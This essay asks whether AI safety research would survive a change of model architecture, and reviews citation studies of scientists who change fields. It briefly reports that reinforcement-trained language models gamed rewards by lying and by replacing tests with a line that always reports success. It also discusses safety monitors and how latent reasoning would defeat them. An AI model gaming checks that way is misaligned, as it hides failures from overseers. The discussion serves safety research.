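A change of architecture might damage safety research even if the field has no paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Jon Gauthier, a computer scientist, made this argument in 2018 after attending a workshop on AI safety. Researchers at the time often studied small, artificial problems in the hope that the solutions would help to control far more powerful systems. Gauthier pointed out that they were assuming future systems would resemble existing ones.

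His example was horse manure. In the 1890s, New York used more than 100,000 horses to move people and goods. Their droppings turned to dust in dry weather and ran into ground-floor apartments in wet weather, and the flies they attracted spread typhoid. The average city horse lasted less than three years at work, and owners often left the bodies in the street. Planners seemed to have two options. They could limit the number of horses, which would have stopped the city growing, or find better ways to remove the waste, which sweepers, carters and glue factories worked on. Then the car replaced the horse, which made the problem irrelevant but created others, such as exhaust fumes and drunk driving, that Gauthier thought nobody in the age of horses could have foreseen.

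Gauthier called the danger a "paradigmatic gap" and described two forms of it. In one, the problem disappears, as it did with horse manure. In the other, the problem remains but needs different solutions. Cars injure pedestrians as runaway horses did, but airbags and stop lights look nothing like the methods used against runaway horses. He distinguished his argument from the familiar dispute about whether it is too early to work on superintelligence. One side of that dispute answers that the problem is so hard that work must start now, but starting early helps little if the work concerns the wrong kind of machine.

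He also said that he meant a technological paradigm, not a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, and he made no claim about incommensurability. The distinction matters because either kind of change can occur without the other. For example, a sanitary engineer in 1910 could understand cars perfectly well and still lose his work because of them.

The analogy has weaknesses. Gauthier says that most large cities had replaced horse-drawn streetcars with electric trolleys by the 1890s, so a planner had some warning. The story is also about the work, and it leaves open whether people who had spent their careers on manure could have become good at preventing car accidents. Kuhn's account is closer to that question.

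Several reviewers Gauthier consulted thought that safety research might transfer from one technological paradigm to the next. He agreed about its most philosophical parts but doubted that the technical work would transfer. Two other reviewers suggested that safety research might itself cause the change of paradigm.

Later events support both replies. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who commented on Gauthier's draft, published a method with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind for training game-playing agents and simulated robots from people's judgements of short video clips. Developers later used the same basic method to train language models, and it became a standard step in making chatbots. A technical solution developed for one class of model was therefore used on another and helped to make the second class popular.

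### Gauthier's list of assumptions in 2026

Gauthier listed nine assumptions that AI researchers then took for granted, and guessed that most would be obsolete within decades. Eight years is too short to test that guess, but some of the assumptions have already weakened.

Three have hardly changed. Developers still train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in a direction that reduces the error. They still build models with a fixed number of weights, and they still rely on probability, since a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens or, if it is a diffusion model, to the possible tokens for each masked position.

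The assumptions about actions and tasks have held up less well. In 2018 the designer of a reinforcement-learning agent usually specified what each of its actions did, as a game's programmer decides what happens when the player turns left. A language model that can run programs and use websites can do things its designer never listed. It still chooses from a fixed set of tokens, which fits the assumption in Gauthier's list, but it can combine them to express almost any action. Developers also don't build such a model for one task, because its users set new tasks in every conversation.

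Another assumption was that training examples are independent draws from an unchanging source. This is still a fair description of learning from a fixed collection of text, but it fits badly when a model learns from the results of its own actions.

Forecasts conflict on how long the first item on the list, the separation of training from use, will last. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports several from 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called language models' inability to keep learning a huge bottleneck that would last for years, and Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the problem might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, the assumption mostly still holds, since few if any leading chatbots openly update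 their own weights after release.

Reward specification is the problem of writing down a goal that a reinforcement-learning agent cannot satisfy in an unwanted way. Gauthier's boldest suggestion was that this problem would matter only as long as researchers relied on reinforcement learning, the last of his nine assumptions, and on several of the others about data and actions.

For a few years he seemed to be right. Byrnes recalls in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that researchers used to collect examples of such failures, including a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many researchers stopped worrying about them, and the worry became almost a joke. A chatbot asked for help making paperclips will help, without planning to turn the world into paperclip factories. Developers then began to train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable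 rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. In some early versions, the models earned the reward by lying and cheating. One loophole in programming tasks was to replace the tests that check the code with a line that always reports success.

Reward specification therefore matters again, in systems that violate at least one of the assumptions Gauthier had tied it to. His argument may be sound as a warning, but it was a poor guide to which problem would disappear. He had expected any such list to look silly in hindsight. The list's largest omission is that AI systems would gain most of their abilities by learning to predict human writing, the change that matters most in Byrnes's argument.

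### How large a change has to be

In a later forum exchange, two participants disagreed about how much of the old work a technological change destroys. One argued that most progress in many fields comes from small improvements to parts that combine freely. Deep learning researchers, for example, can improve training data, optimisers and attention separately, and even a larger change, such as the state-space model Mamba, can keep many or most of the earlier components. The other replied that small improvements add up in this way only after someone has solved a field's central problem, which had happened in deep learning but not in alignment, so minor advances in alignment would probably not survive the next change. If the first participant is right, a safety researcher would have to replace one tool at a time; if the second is right, nearly all of them at once.

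Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who often writes about AI, places kinds of AI in a family tree and measures the size of a change by where it branches off. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) addresses people who think artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as a person in all areas, is far away because language models cannot reach it. Alexander lists the discoveries that led to current models, including neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and written chains of reasoning in 2024. He then considers how recent the last common ancestor of AGI and language models would be. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about language models, thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, which would place the branching point after 2010.

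Alexander estimates when the next discovery will arrive using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. His figures match the formula *t/(t + T)*, which gives the chance of another discovery of a given size within *t* years if the last one came *T* years ago. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of another discovery of that size is one in two within nine years and one in four within three. Deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives one in four within a little over five years. The evidence is thin because the estimate for each kind of discovery rests on a single interval. The same formula gives a one in four chance of another discovery the size of written reasoning, which was two years old, within eight months.

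That last figure suggests why the family tree can mislead a safety researcher. Written reasoning is the youngest branch on it. A developer could replace it with latent reasoning and keep the transformer, deep learning and everything else, so the change would count as minor on the tree. But people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would lose that text. How much a change disrupts safety research depends on which part of the model each practice uses, not on how old that part is.

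Alexander also argues that companies will not risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and then progress would resume where it left off. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into building bigger models, and companies now have the hardware for them. If he is right, safety researchers could have only months to prepare for an unfamiliar system that is as capable as the old one from the start. They may get more notice if a new design is attractive for other reasons. For example, Inception already sells diffusion models because they are fast, even though autoregressive models are still improving.

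### Why good behaviour may not carry over

Byrnes expects a much larger change, and he thinks it would undermine the evidence that makes many safety researchers hopeful. *Foom & Doom 2* contrasts two ways a system can become competent. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next, and then writes it. Much of the writing it learns from is helpful and considerate, so the model acquires these habits too. Byrnes thinks human brains work differently, as would the "brain-like" AI he expects someone to invent. Such a system predicts the results of possible plans, estimates how rewarding each would be and carries out the best one. It would learn facts about kindness by watching kind people, but this would not give it the goal of being kind.

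Byrnes uses numbers he admits are made up to illustrate how little he thinks reinforcement learning adds to current models. The chance that a model produces a correct proof of a hard theorem might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 per cent after it has learned from text, 1 per cent after training on human feedback and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The chance rises by about 49.5 factors of ten in total, and learning from text accounts for about 47 of them. But a user would notice the last step most, because the model goes from almost always failing to succeeding nearly one time in three. Byrnes accepts that his generalisation might fail if developers use much more reinforcement learning, and thinks they should worry more in that case.

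*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) turns this into a dilemma about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, Byrnes thinks they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and ASI will come from a different kind of system. If developers change language models so that they do get that far, he thinks the models will have to pursue results by whatever means work. Either way, the good behaviour of today's chatbots would be little evidence of how ASI would behave. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning already plays a growing part in training, that a system that began by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it improved, and that Byrnes had not shown that a model could not learn by imitation how people invent things. The second objection is the most damaging,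 because it describes a route to ASI on which some of the good behaviour survives.

If Byrnes is right, several safety methods would fail together. Training on human feedback reinforces some of the behaviours a language model already has, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A brain-like system would start with no such behaviours. Another method uses weaker, trusted AI systems to check samples of a stronger system's work. Suppose the stronger system has spent six months building a company and learning as it went. To judge even one of its decisions, the checker would have to learn most of what the stronger system had learned, so checking a thousandth of the decisions would take nearly as much work as checking all of them.

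None of this can be tested directly yet, because nobody has built the system in question, but we can check how Byrnes's view of language models has held up. In December 2025 he still guessed that they would plateau before reaching AGI. Two months later he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that "plateau" had been the wrong word, because the models might keep improving in some respects and never match people in others. He supposed that he would once have been surprised by how much they could do.

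In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He writes that many of them readily grant that the algorithms might change in important ways, but answer every other question as if no change were coming. He offers no survey, and the contrast helps his own argument. If his description is accurate, these researchers resemble the scientists Kuhn described, who talk well about their current research but are often poor at describing its foundations.

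The two camps can understand each other, though. Much of the optimists' writing makes sense to Byrnes once he imagines that Anthropic's chatbot Claude keeps getting smarter and loses its remaining oddities. This is close to what Kuhn meant by translation. It also suggests that the dispute is mostly an ordinary disagreement over forecasts, which does not require incommensurability.

In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes advises safety researchers to hedge by preparing for different classes of algorithm. He told Shapira that he is glad for others to work on language models. He also thinks that, for alignment, brain-like AI would have more in common with the agents that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with language models. If so, a researcher who studied those agents might be better prepared than someone who has worked only on chatbots. Kuhn's prediction about career stage would then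 need to be amended, since long experience might help or hinder depending on which systems it came from.

### Four changes and the practices they affect

Kuhn told Toulmin that whether a change is revolutionary depends on who experiences it. This also applies to the model classes now in use or under study, because each removes something that a particular group of safety researchers works on.

Some of these losses would be partial. In hybrids such as IBM's Granite models, a researcher could still read attention patterns in part of the network. If a diffusion model finishes one block of text before it starts the next, a monitor could read the finished text after each block. Substitutes may also exist for the material that is lost, and researchers have begun to test existing methods on several of these systems.

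Learning after deployment would affect the most safety researchers, because nearly every safety practice assumes that the model stays the same. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk at a conference on lifelong learning, makes this point about evaluation and alignment, including the usual methods of training on feedback. Byrnes has pointed out that developers can now reset a language model and repeat a test as often as they like. A system that learned continually would be slightly different after reading the morning newspaper, and every earlier result would be open to question.

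| Change | Safety practice | What the practice relies on now | What researchers would have instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How information moves between words: a running summary replaces attention | Tracing which earlier words influenced a later one by reading attention patterns | A separate score for each pair of words | A summary of fixed size that mixes many words together |
| The order of generation: the model refines many words at once | Checking an answer as the model writes it, and stopping it partway | An opening that stays fixed once the model has written it | A draft with gaps, whose opening words may come last |
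| Reasoning without words | Reading a model's reasoning for signs of cheating or deception | Sentences that a person or a second program can read | Vectors with no agreed translation into words |
| Learning after deployment | Testing a model before release and relying on the results afterwards | Weights that stay the same in use | Weights that no longer match the tested version |

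## Publication records: how scientists fare when they change direction

Safety researchers who can no longer read a model's attention patterns or written reasoning have to learn something new, but few have had to do this yet. But millions of other scientists have changed direction, and the citations to their papers roughly show how well the new work went.

In one of the largest studies of researchers who change direction, *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.72 million American patents. They found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely the new work was to be highly cited. They call this the pivot penalty.

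### How to measure a pivot

Hill and colleagues compare the journals that a paper cites with the journals that its author cited over the previous three years. They count the references to each journal, which gives one list of numbers for the past, *p*, and another for the new paper, *n*. The cosine of the angle between the two lists is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have no journal in common. Pivot size is one minus the cosine:

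*pivot size = 1 − (p · n) / (|p| |n|)*

Suppose a researcher's past references across four venues are (6, 3, 1, 0), and a new paper's are (2, 1, 0, 7). The products of matching entries sum to 12 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 15. The length of each list is the square root of the sum of its squares, which gives √46 ≈ 6.78 and √54 ≈ 7.35. The cosine is 15 divided by the product of the lengths, or about 0.30, and the pivot size is about 0.70. Seven of the new paper's ten references are to a venue the researcher had never cited. If the new references were (5, 4, 1, 0) instead, the cosine would be about 0.98 and the pivot size about 0.02.

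Three researchers who published on COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the range of pivot sizes. One had worked on the mathematics of urban crime before writing about forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95. Another had studied vaccines against HIV and influenza before working on a COVID-19 vaccine, a pivot of 0.51. The third had already studied a related coronavirus in camels and had a pivot of 0.18. When a paper has several authors, Hill and colleagues average the individual pivot sizes.

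### How large the penalty is

The study counts a paper as highly cited if it is in the top 5 per cent for its field and year. Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent were highly cited, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. The pattern held in 93.5 per cent of the 153 scientific fields with enough papers to test, and in 91.3 per cent of patent classes. It has also grown stronger over the past five decades.

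These figures cover only papers that a journal or conference accepted. Hill and colleagues also followed 1.07 million preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots were published within five years, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest were, so the penalty would be larger if the figures included unpublished papers.

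People who make large pivots may differ from people who don't, though, and this accounts for a good part of the gap. Among papers from 2005 to 2010 by authors who had published repeatedly in the same journal, those with the largest possible pivot were 7.5 percentage points less likely to be highly cited than those with the smallest. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers only with that researcher's other papers, the difference was 4.1 points. The second figure is the better guide to what a given person might lose by changing direction.

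The remaining penalty may arise because researchers do weaker work outside their expertise, or because readers overlook authors they don't know. To separate the two, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal, where the readers should be much the same. The penalty shrank again, from 4.1 points to 3.1. An unfamiliar audience therefore seems to explain about a quarter of the penalty within a person's own work, and perhaps more, since readers of one journal can still favour names they know.

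*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a similar penalty among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have hardly any expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who published in the new discipline appeared to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage, which suggests that admissions committees partly wanted reassurance. But applicants who changed discipline and got in were also less likely to graduate, so the committees' caution may have been justified. Commitment to an old paradigm can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty appears before applicants have begun their careers.

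In the pivot study, impact falls steadily the further scientists move from their earlier work. This fits the prediction that skill carries over to new problems to the extent that they resemble old ones. But the study measures distance by journals, which are a crude stand-in for the problems a researcher knows how to solve, so the support is weaker than it looks.

### When events force the move

Most scientists choose when to change direction. Safety researchers may not be able to, so the more informative cases are those where something outside a researcher's control prompted the change.

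When a journal retracts a paper, researchers who had been building on it have a reason to change direction. Hill and colleagues started with 13,455 retracted papers and identified 164,988 researchers who had cited one before its retraction but had not written it. They compared these researchers with 162,793 others who had cited different papers from the same journal and year and had published at a similar rate.

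After a retraction, the affected researchers' pivots grew by 0.025 on average relative to the comparison group, and their chance of writing a highly cited paper fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 researchers who had cited the retracted paper more than once, pivots grew by 0.037 and their chance fell by 0.7 points. These changes are small, as expected when most people have cited the paper only in passing.

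Hill and colleagues then estimated the penalty for changing direction by assuming that a retraction hurts later papers only by making people move. They got 16 to 19 percentage points for the largest possible pivot, more than twice the figure for ordinary moves. The assumption is doubtful, because a retraction may also waste a year of someone's work or make readers suspicious of everyone in the area, and either could reduce citations without any change of direction. The direct comparison is therefore more trustworthy than the steeper estimate.

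A smaller test used a 2015 project that tried to repeat 100 psychology studies and failed to reproduce the results of 64. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited those 64 studies also made somewhat larger pivots afterwards and wrote fewer highly cited papers.

Unlike a retraction, a new model class leaves old results true of the old models. The pandemic is a closer parallel, since it gave scientists an important new subject without discrediting their earlier work. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 from 2020. Those papers had little time to collect citations, so the researchers judged each one by how often earlier papers in the same journal had been highly cited. By that measure, COVID-19 papers with larger pivots also did worse.

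The penalty was less uniform for COVID-19 papers, however. Larger pivots went with worse results in 59.5 per cent of fields, compared with 89.5 per cent for other papers that year. Urgent demand may have made journals more willing to accept newcomers, or many fields may have had too few COVID-19 papers for a reliable estimate, which would push the share towards half.

The pandemic also gives little support to the idea that young scientists move first. In 82 per cent of fields, scientists who published on COVID-19 had longer careers on average than colleagues who published on other subjects. Senior researchers may have had the money and contacts to start quickly, and we cannot tell from the data who had the best ideas.

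### Whether veterans pay more

Hill and colleagues found that, among papers published in 2010, the pivot penalty was about 0.1 percentage points steeper for each extra year of a researcher's career. They call this difference small, and it is for a single year, but over thirty years it adds up to about half of the original penalty.

But veterans also start from a higher level. According to the same equation, a researcher at the very beginning of a career has a 10.2 per cent chance of writing a highly cited paper without a pivot and a 3.8 per cent chance with the largest pivot. For someone thirty years in, the figures are 13.3 and 3.7 per cent. (All the figures without a pivot are above 5 per cent, probably because the study left out people with fewer than five papers.) The veteran loses more by moving but ends up about level with the beginner, so on this evidence an employer hiring for an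 entirely unfamiliar problem would have little reason to prefer either.

The pattern changes when each researcher's papers are compared with one another and recent publication rate is held constant. The estimated penalty is then 5.0 percentage points for researchers in their first three years, 3.7 for those with four to nine years and 3.1 for those with ten or more. The samples are small enough that these differences could be due to chance, but they run opposite to what one would expect from Kuhn's account.

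Zeng, Shen and colleagues found in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) that scientists who switched topics often in the first twelve years of their careers had fewer papers and fewer citations. Early exploration may still help later. In a survey of 270 life scientists, described by the Institute for Future Initiatives at the University of Tokyo, Pauline Mattsson and Sotaro Shibayama found that exploring several topics during training built general creative skills, and that the benefits lasted for more than ten years after the scientists had changed topic. If that holds in AI safety, a student who works on two or three model classes might publish less at first but adapt more easily later.

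None of these studies includes people who tried to change direction and gave up before publishing. If veterans were more likely to give up, the studies would overstate how adaptable veterans are.

### Colleagues, money and hiring

Collaboration seems an obvious remedy, because team members can combine what they know. Researchers who turned to COVID-19 evidently thought so. Their papers had, on average, 1.5 more authors than was normal for the field, an increase of 28 per cent, and unusually many of those authors had never worked together before.

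Larger teams and teams with new members produced more successful papers on average. But within each kind of team, papers with larger pivots still did worse, and this held for papers both with and without grants. When Hill and colleagues controlled for team size, new co-authors, funding, career age and past success together, a substantial penalty remained. Researchers were not randomly assigned to these conditions, so a well-chosen colleague might still help, but the result suggests that simply adding people or money does not remove the penalty.

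Hill and colleagues suggest that an organisation that wants to enter a new area may do better to hire people who are already expert in it than to redirect its own staff. This advice is hard for a safety team facing a new model class to apply, because the experts it would need may not exist. Someone who has built diffusion language models for years knows the architecture but may never have looked for hidden faults in a model, so moving to safety work would be a pivot for them too. Hill and colleagues do not compare these two kinds of pivot, and which works better probably depends on whether the architecture or the safety problem takes longer to learn.

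### Why the measure could miss a change of architecture

The measure of pivot size works best when researchers who change subject also start citing different journals, as a virologist who takes up economics will. A safety researcher who moves from transformers to diffusion language models may go on citing the same three or four machine-learning conferences and the same preprint servers, so the measure could understate the change.

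In the invented example above, the paper with references (5, 4, 1, 0) had a pivot size of only 0.02. The score would be the same even if the paper's author had spent a year learning how diffusion models work and rebuilding every tool. The paper with a pivot size of 0.70 might apply a familiar method to transformers and cite a neuroscience journal for background.

The measure can also overstate a change of direction. Hill and colleagues explain that publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal. Suppose six of our researcher's past references were to last year's edition of a conference, and the new paper has six to this year's edition but otherwise cites the same venues as before. The lists become (6, 3, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 6), which gives a pivot size of 0.78 even though the researcher has not changed direction.

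This may be why, of the ten fields where bigger pivots did not go with lower impact, the three largest are in computing (distributed computing, computer hardware and a miscellaneous category). The main computing fields show the usual penalty, but its exact size may not apply to machine learning. A better measure for AI safety would compare the models, tools and kinds of evidence in a researcher's old and new papers. Someone would have to code these by hand or with a language model.

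### Critics and contrary results

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had one evaluator assess an earlier version of the pivot study. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the work but thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also questioned measuring pivots by journal instead of by field, and added that rewards might come late and that journals' preferences might have changed.

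In the published version, the penalty is similar whether citations are counted over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition could explain it only if recognition took more than a decade. The penalty also appears when pivot size is calculated from 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals. Changing journal preferences are harder to rule out, particularly as an explanation for why the penalty has grown.

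The concern about benefits seems to me the most important for AI safety.

The study measures how a paper fared when its author changed direction, but not what the author learned or what the new field gained. One early paper that exposed a serious fault in a new kind of model could justify several that nobody cited.

Other studies seem to contradict the penalty. *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' later papers with their own earlier ones and found that the more they changed direction, the more their impact improved. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) points to a likely reason for this improvement. Successful scientists switch less, and among scientists with similar past success, the link between switching and later performance almost disappears. People whose recent papers did badly are more likely to look for a new topic, and many of them would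 have improved anyway. In Physics Today's *the impact of switching research fields*, An Zeng adds that such correlations do not show whether the move or the new idea came first.

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* reports a third result, which is harder to dismiss. Biomedical papers were more likely to be hits when their authors published far from their home disciplines. This may be compatible with the pivot study's finding, because this study looks at where a paper appears and the pivot study looks at what it cites. A team that takes a familiar method to a new audience could show a large change on the first measure and almost none on the second. Safety researchers who try a trusted transformer tool on a state-space model would be doing something similar.

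### Tests of Planck's remark

Planck's claim that opponents of a new truth die without changing their minds is about belief, which citations measure only indirectly. In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the claim by comparing the ages of 67 British scientists with what they had said about the evolution of species in the decade after *On the Origin of Species* appeared. Those who held out tended to be older, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted evolution, so Darwin had been too pessimistic about whether experienced naturalists would accept it. Older scientists who accepted evolution did so about as quickly as younger ones.

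Geologists' acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's surface is made of moving plates, contradicted Planck more clearly. Peter Messeri found in 1988 that senior geologists had adopted the theory sooner than junior ones. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, suggest that senior people may have had broader experience or less to lose.

In a 2019 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin took Planck's remark more literally. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active and compared their fields with similar fields whose leading scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field. Non-collaborators published about 8 per cent more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Many of these papers came from outsiders to the field,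 who drew on different earlier work. Few of the dead scientists could have blocked rivals directly, for example by editing a journal or sitting on a grant panel, so outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge them.

This is good evidence that eminent people can keep others out of a field, but it does not show that they refuse to change their minds. For AI safety, it suggests looking at who leads a research area as well as how old its members are.

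Kuhn's own claim was about commitment to a paradigm, which *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) separates from age in examining which scientists move into AI from other fields. Mid-career scientists were the most likely to move, which fits neither Planck's view nor the cliché about youth. But the longer people had been in their current field, the less likely they were to leave it, as Kuhn would have expected. Scientists were also less likely to switch in years when they published a lot.

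Some researchers have tried to measure innovation with the disruption index, which scores a paper highly if later papers cite it without also citing its sources, as if it had replaced them. Chemistry World's *Scientists produce more novel but less disruptive work as they age* describes an analysis of more than 12.5 million scientists, who combined ideas in more novel ways as they aged but scored lower on disruption. Baten (2025) found that teams with more beginners scored higher. Switching topics may also help. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this literature, lists a 2025 study by Yang of 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers, in which one standard deviation more switching made papers 39 per cent more likely to be disruptive.

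These results support Kuhn's claim about innovators only if the disruption index measures innovation. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that it does not, and that the age study shows only that younger and older researchers cite differently. The objection is strong because a veteran who knows the history of a problem will cite more of it, and later authors may copy those references, which lowers the veteran's score even if the new idea is just as original as a younger researcher's.

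### Machine learning after 2012

The closest precedent for a change of model class is machine learning's shift to deep learning. In 2012 the convolutional network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning began to displace the statistical methods that most of the field used. Bao and colleagues followed the careers of more than 5,000 researchers active at the leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before that contest.

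Previously successful researchers and members of established teams adapted more slowly. People who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers, but after the change those papers had less impact. Most researchers settled on a moderate change, but impact per author kept rising among those who moved further away.

That looks like the reverse of the pivot penalty, probably because the audience changed direction too. In most of the pivots that Hill and colleagues counted, a researcher left one group of readers for another, and neither group's interests changed. After 2012 the leading conferences turned to deep learning, so researchers who didn't switch were losing readers. Bao and colleagues report that their findings hold when they account for the topic's popularity, but that influence is hard to remove completely in a field that grew so fast.

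If diffusion or latent-reasoning models replaced current ones, safety researchers might therefore gain by moving far from their earlier work, and those with the best reputations might be the last to do it. If the new models remained marginal, the usual penalty for changing direction would apply. Researchers have to choose before they know which will happen, so a successful researcher who is slow to move isn't necessarily being rigid.

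### What citations leave out

The number of citations a paper gets depends on how many people work on its subject. A paper reporting a dangerous flaw in a rare kind of model might get few citations, while one introducing a flawed test for popular models might get thousands. Priestley's nitric oxide test would have been cited very often. Safety work that a company keeps private would get no citations.

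The pivot study also gives little evidence of how quickly people recover. It compares each paper with its author's work from the previous three years, so a researcher who stays with a new subject soon has a small pivot size again, however well or badly they are doing. A safety team would want to know whether a transformer specialist needs three months or three years to find real faults in a diffusion model. Finding out would require following individual researchers through the change.

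## Interviews and surveys: language researchers after large language models

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to translate, summarise and otherwise handle human language, have already been through a change of this kind. In 2017 they usually trained a separate system for each task. By the end of 2022 anyone could ask one chatbot to do many of those tasks. Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts this change in the words of 19 researchers, from doctoral students to heads of department. They describe things that publication records leave out, such as what they expected, when they changed their minds and which work they gave up. But they were recalling events up to eight years old and already knew the outcome, which may have made them remember their doubts or foresight as stronger than they were.

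### Who saw the change coming

Many people in NLP were unimpressed when the transformer appeared in the summer of 2017. At a workshop in New York, Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its inventors, stressed how little knowledge of language had gone into the design. Ellie Pavlick, now an assistant professor at Brown University, remembers that most of the audience dismissed it as a collection of hacks. Ray Mooney, who directs the AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, found it only mildly interesting. Nazneen Rajani, then his doctoral student, remembers thinking it looked like a turning point.

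Kuhn would have expected the professor to doubt and the student to be excited, but other people's memories fit his account less well. Thomas McCoy, now an assistant professor at Yale, was on a research team that summer whose members all agreed that transformers were a passing fad. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, missed the paper and thinks hardly anyone could have predicted from it what would follow.

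In October 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer that researchers could adapt to a new task with a little extra training. It broke records on many benchmarks, the standard tests the field used to measure progress. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, recalls that people dropped many projects. Anna Rogers, then a postdoctoral researcher, went along when her group decided to work on BERT because everyone else was.

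Sam Bowman, an associate professor at New York University, helped run a public ranking of benchmark results and often had to check new entries before they appeared on it. He noticed that more and more of them used old or simple ideas at a larger scale. Most of his colleagues assumed that transformers would need new breakthroughs to get much better than BERT, but he began to wonder what would happen if the models kept growing. He may have been unusually open-minded, but he also saw every result as it came in.

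OpenAI's GPT-3, released in June 2020, was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor, and users could teach it a new task in a few lines of English. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried it on the topics of his recent students' dissertations. He realised that he could probably reproduce five years of a student's work in a month, and he describes the experience as a "career-existential crisis". Potts gave GPT-3 logic questions that he expected it to fail, to show colleagues that it was a party trick. After several attempts he admitted to them that he was wrong.

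Both men were well established, and both changed their minds once they could try the system themselves. Callison-Burch adds that GPT-3 had prepared him for ChatGPT, which came out two years later. His experience resembles the playing-card experiment that Kuhn admired, in which people recognized altered cards much more easily after seeing the first few.

### What the field believed in 2022

By 2020 NLP researchers were arguing bitterly over whether language models understand anything. Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller compared a language model to a very clever octopus that eavesdrops on messages between people on land. They argued that the octopus might learn to imitate the messages fluently but would never know what they were about. Michael, still a student, wrote a rebuttal as long as a research paper. Bender read a draft and corrected some of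 his misunderstandings.

A later paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of ever larger models divided the field further. Kalika Bali, a senior researcher at Microsoft Research India, thought it raised good points but disliked how the whole community lined up for or against it. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate at Princeton, saw people she admired on both sides and did not know which to join.

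In May and June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), including Bowman, tried to find out how common different views were in the field. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and guessed how many others would. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* analyses answers from 327 researchers who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5 per cent of those who qualified.

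| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Text-only tests can measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
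| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on disciplines such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science | 82% | 53% |

Respondents thought believers in scaling were almost three times as common as they actually were. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student at his first major conference, remembers reading the survey's statements and thinking that some of the people behind them sounded like "nutcases". Before ChatGPT came out, he dismissed those who expected scaling to lead to general intelligence.

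The 83 per cent who did not agree with the statement about scaling were not necessarily rigid. The statement covered every important problem and allowed only techniques that already existed, and developers have since added new training methods as well as scale. The respondents' forecast about linguistics and cognitive science looks worse. Sixty-one per cent thought that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would clearly draw on the last 50 years of research in those fields. This surprised Michael and colleagues, because the leading systems of 2022 hardly did so.

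Respondents' opinions were only weakly related to the groups they belonged to. People in industry worried less about the influence of private firms, and this was the strongest correlation between any group and any answer, at −0.25 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. None of the ten strongest correlations involved seniority, but having more than 20 publications did go with a small cluster of opinions, including that most NLP research is of dubious value and that work on explaining models is on the wrong track. The sample leaned towards Americans and Twitter users, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact percentages.

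### Doing science on a company's product

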